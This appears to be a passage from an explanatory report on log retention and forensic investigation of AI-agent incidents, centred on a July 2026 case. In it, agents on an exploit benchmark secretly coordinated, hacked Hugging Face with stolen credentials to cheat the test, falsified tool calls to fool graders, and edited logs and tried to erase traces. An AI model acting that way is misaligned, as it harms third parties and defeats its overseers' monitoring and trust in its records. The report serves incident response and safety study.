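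OMB cancelled the old requirements in May 2026, partly because most agencies had found it impractical and too expensive to keep vast amounts of data without a clear use. The new memo requires agencies to give logs to the FBI and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, after a known or suspected break-in, within the requested time "to the greatest extent practicable". The memo's five-level scoring system covers alerts, retention, protection, the inventory of equipment and the share of equipment with usable logs, but not how long agencies take to hand logs over. Its only condition about speed is that agencies collect logs "in a timely manner", and it doesn't set a time limit.

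CISA's guidance on the memo, published on 20 August, comes closer to a drill. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that it includes a checklist for testing whether logs are usable, timely and detailed enough, and warns that a connected log source can still be useless in an incident. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells help with these rules, says agencies should log the prompts, decisions and actions of their AI agents and state how quickly log data must become available.

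Agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach the first level above zero and until July 2027 to reach the fourth of the five. Their scores will show how many systems have searchable logs, but an agency could score well without ever timing an export.

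## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reconstructed

The hardest published test of agents' records so far was a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each had to work out what the same group of agents had done. For several days, nobody knew that the two companies' problems had the same cause. Both companies have since described their evidence, as has an outside team that reviewed OpenAI's evidence.

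Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how to cheat on the test, and took over parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

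### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. An online replay, also titled *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, lists 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The first dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours later.

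The main source for these actions was the logs that the agents left on a sandbox outside Hugging Face. Another company's customer had rented the sandbox, and the agents had used it as a base. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the attack. Its staff then matched the commands in them to the company's own logs.

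This was partly luck, because if the sandbox's owner had shut it down a day earlier, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own systems, without the commands that the agents ran elsewhere. A preservation request to the hosting company would have helped only while the sandbox still existed. Good downstream logs would have preserved Hugging Face's part of the evidence whether or not the sandbox still existed.

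The total counts only recovered actions, so it is a minimum. The agents also sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files that Hugging Face's investigators could not see.

Hugging Face said in its July disclosure that it did not know which model had attacked it, and the recovered commands did not settle the question. Better logs would hardly have helped, because the agents used stolen credentials, and a downstream log records such actions under the credential owner's name. The commands also left the motive uncertain. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR had access to the agents' written reasoning and used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of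 other agents' attempts. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the reasoning is only the agents' own account. But agents with either motive might run the same commands, so Hugging Face could not have used its logs to tell the two motives apart.

### Hosted models that refused the evidence

Hugging Face used AI models to sort the recovered log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The models rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They also deciphered most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

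The staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

A company can remove this obstacle by choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A better log would not have removed it, because an accurate log of an attack has to include the details of the attack.

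The log was also noisy. SANS, a security training organisation, describes it as full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. SANS advises defenders to rebuild their systems from clean copies instead of trying to reconstruct an attack path that an agent may have hallucinated. Rebuilding is a sound way to restore a service, but it doesn't show which customers' data an intruder read. Hugging Face both rebuilt its compromised machines and analysed the log. Its disclosure reports how much time the models saved but gives no error rate.

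### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble. Most involved Artifactory, the server from which agents could install software packages. The agents had turned it into a message board.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet without permission | The report mentions none |
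| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had gained administrator control of the package server | Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server | Staff stopped ExploitGym and began a wider investigation |

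The responders on 27 June had interpreted the evidence correctly. But when OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents had built a new board on the replacement server.

To prevent this, OpenAI needed a rule about which findings must reach which people, and a shared case file where the responders of 5 July would have found the notes from 27 June. More detailed logs would not have been enough. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such findings.

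OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its methods after studying the incident. Someone must also act on an alert. Under the new procedure, the teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A similar rule on 27 June might have stopped the run.

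### How two investigations became one

OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.

OpenAI did not at first connect the alert of 19 July to the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff traced some of the activity to an account on an outside storage service, where agents had been leaving files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved from that account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

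The two companies' logs shared no correlation identifier, so the match depended on the credentials, the hostname and the storage account. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because unrelated intruders can use the same leaked password. But the hostname pointed to OpenAI, and a second intruder would have been unlikely to use the same storage account.

A trace identifier would not have helped, because these requests took indirect routes and an attacker has no reason to preserve one. OpenAI knew its own server's hostname on 17 July. If the companies had compared hostnames and account names in their first conversation, they might have found the connection up to three days sooner, depending on what Hugging Face had already found.

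### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked mainly from transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and from a copy of the message board. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | Share of relevant board activity covered |
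|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a broader search | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. This method is reasonable for studying those steps, but it can miss anything the company had not yet recognised. The later search used the simpler rule of returning every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. It found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

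The reviewers learned much more from the larger set. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in the transcripts.

### Testing coverage with 100 messages

To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. A two-way reconciliation also checks in the other direction, from transcripts to messages.

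In the first test, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of traceable messages could have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%. A more thorough search by OpenAI later traced six of the same 15. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%. It had probably missed a few, so METR settled on an estimate of roughly 30%.

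With the larger set of transcripts, METR repeated the test on 100 new messages about any subject. It traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For six more, it could identify the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section. One message remained unexplained. The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%, which is consistent with METR's estimate that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

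That figure doesn't cover the whole attack. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board would have posted no messages there for METR to sample, and the search for the board's address would have missed its transcript. METR knew that agents had also communicated in other places, though its scans suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

Much of this work would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had kept a register of every run, with an identifier and a final count of entries for each. The reviewers could have compared the register with the transcripts they received and listed what was missing. Sequence numbers would have shown the gaps within each transcript. Neither would have revealed activity that the harness never recorded.

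Some of the gaps occurred when an agent's container was reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two of the sampled messages, both from the same agent, fell into such a gap. That agent's later reasoning mentions messages that it had apparently written but did not remember sending. Copying each entry to another machine before carrying out the call would have saved the lost sections.

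### Actions without times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. Some runs lasted days, so it was hard to say who had discovered something first.

METR estimated the times itself. The real time sometimes appeared during an agent's work, for example when the agent ran a command that prints the date. METR collected these times and spaced the actions between them evenly. If 10:00 appeared and then 10:20, with three actions in between, METR would date them to 10:05, 10:10 and 10:15.

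To check the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests somewhat understate the method's errors, because known times tend to be close together and errors are larger where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these fell between known times, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes.

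The times are precise enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, but not always which of two agents acted first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method later spread did. METR could not say why other agents had adopted the later method, and one possible explanation was that its times were wrong.

A timestamp in every log entry would have removed this difficulty, except for the usual differences between clocks. The 20 exact times show that OpenAI had this information somewhere for at least some actions. Adding it to the transcripts as they were written would have taken far less work than recovering it afterwards.

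### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent falsified. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

A search is most likely to find the obvious cases. METR says that its search missed some falsified calls, so the real share is probably higher, and that it can't rule out subtler ones. It thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely, partly because it saw no moderately skilled attempts, and it would expect to see some if such tampering were happening.

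OpenAI's report seems to contradict METR's finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy, or if OpenAI meant only other attempts, such as those during training. The reports appeared on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

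As in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain would not have exposed the false results, but a separate record of what actually ran could have. However, some agents at OpenAI had gained administrator control of the machine hosting their sandbox and could have tampered with a recorder there, so the recorder would have had to run on a different machine.

Many agents found log files that they could edit, and some edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, which came from a separate mechanism as a precaution. METR found no case before 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier part of its real transcript.

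The message board's contents are less certain, because agents had administrator access to the system that stored it by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, since it saw them try to change messages and fail, but it had no transcripts from those last days. If OpenAI had copied each entry to separate storage as it arrived, the later break-in would not have raised this doubt.

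### Analysts that were also AI

Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could have read only a fraction of them in six days. METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided.

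The AI analysts made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which three to six were real.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR says it noticed no instance of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

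Reconstructions of the same event can differ even on basic facts. The METR and OpenAI reports both describe an agent that posted Hugging Face credentials to the board at about 09:40 on 10 July, but METR counts two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

Giving each tool call its own structured entry would solve part of this problem, because an ordinary program could then count calls or credentials without interpreting any text. Investigators could also hide known examples in the data and measure how many the AI analysts find. Using an analyst model from a different company than the agent's would reduce the risk that it leaves out evidence against a related model. People would still have to read the passages on which a conclusion depends, because none of these measures would let a program decide whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

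### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period under review, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the review. A reader could reasonably object that the company under investigation had too much control over the result.

METR's report partly addresses this objection. METR was free to publish the scope and terms, and the report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credit. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

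OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. When METR proposed a much broader set of data on 3 August, OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, and they went ahead with the 285 transcripts. After METR's test showed how little these covered, OpenAI collected the larger set and invited the team back. METR praises OpenAI for sharing so much so early.

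These replies are persuasive about the data, because METR could use the sampling test to measure for itself what was missing. They are less persuasive about the redactions, because readers have to take METR's word that the deleted passages did not matter. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others.

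METR also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or repair plans, so the account of the alerts in June and early July comes from OpenAI alone. The break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July fell outside the period under review. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not rerun it to see how often it would behave the same way.

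Technical measures can do little about such terms. Handing over a hash of the complete collection on the first day, as in a staged export, would not have given METR the right to see the files or to ask about 27 June. Those rights must come from a contract agreed before the incident, or from a law.

Some evidence was outside both companies' control because the agents had left files in public places. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a catalogue of 544 files and other objects from two public repositories that the agents used, of which a threat-monitoring service retrieved 510. The upload times recorded by the service run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September by a group of outside researchers, also relies on public information. It reports many previously undescribed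 kinds of behaviour, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work, and offers its dataset for download. The public files cover only part of the attack, but anyone can compare them with the companies' accounts.
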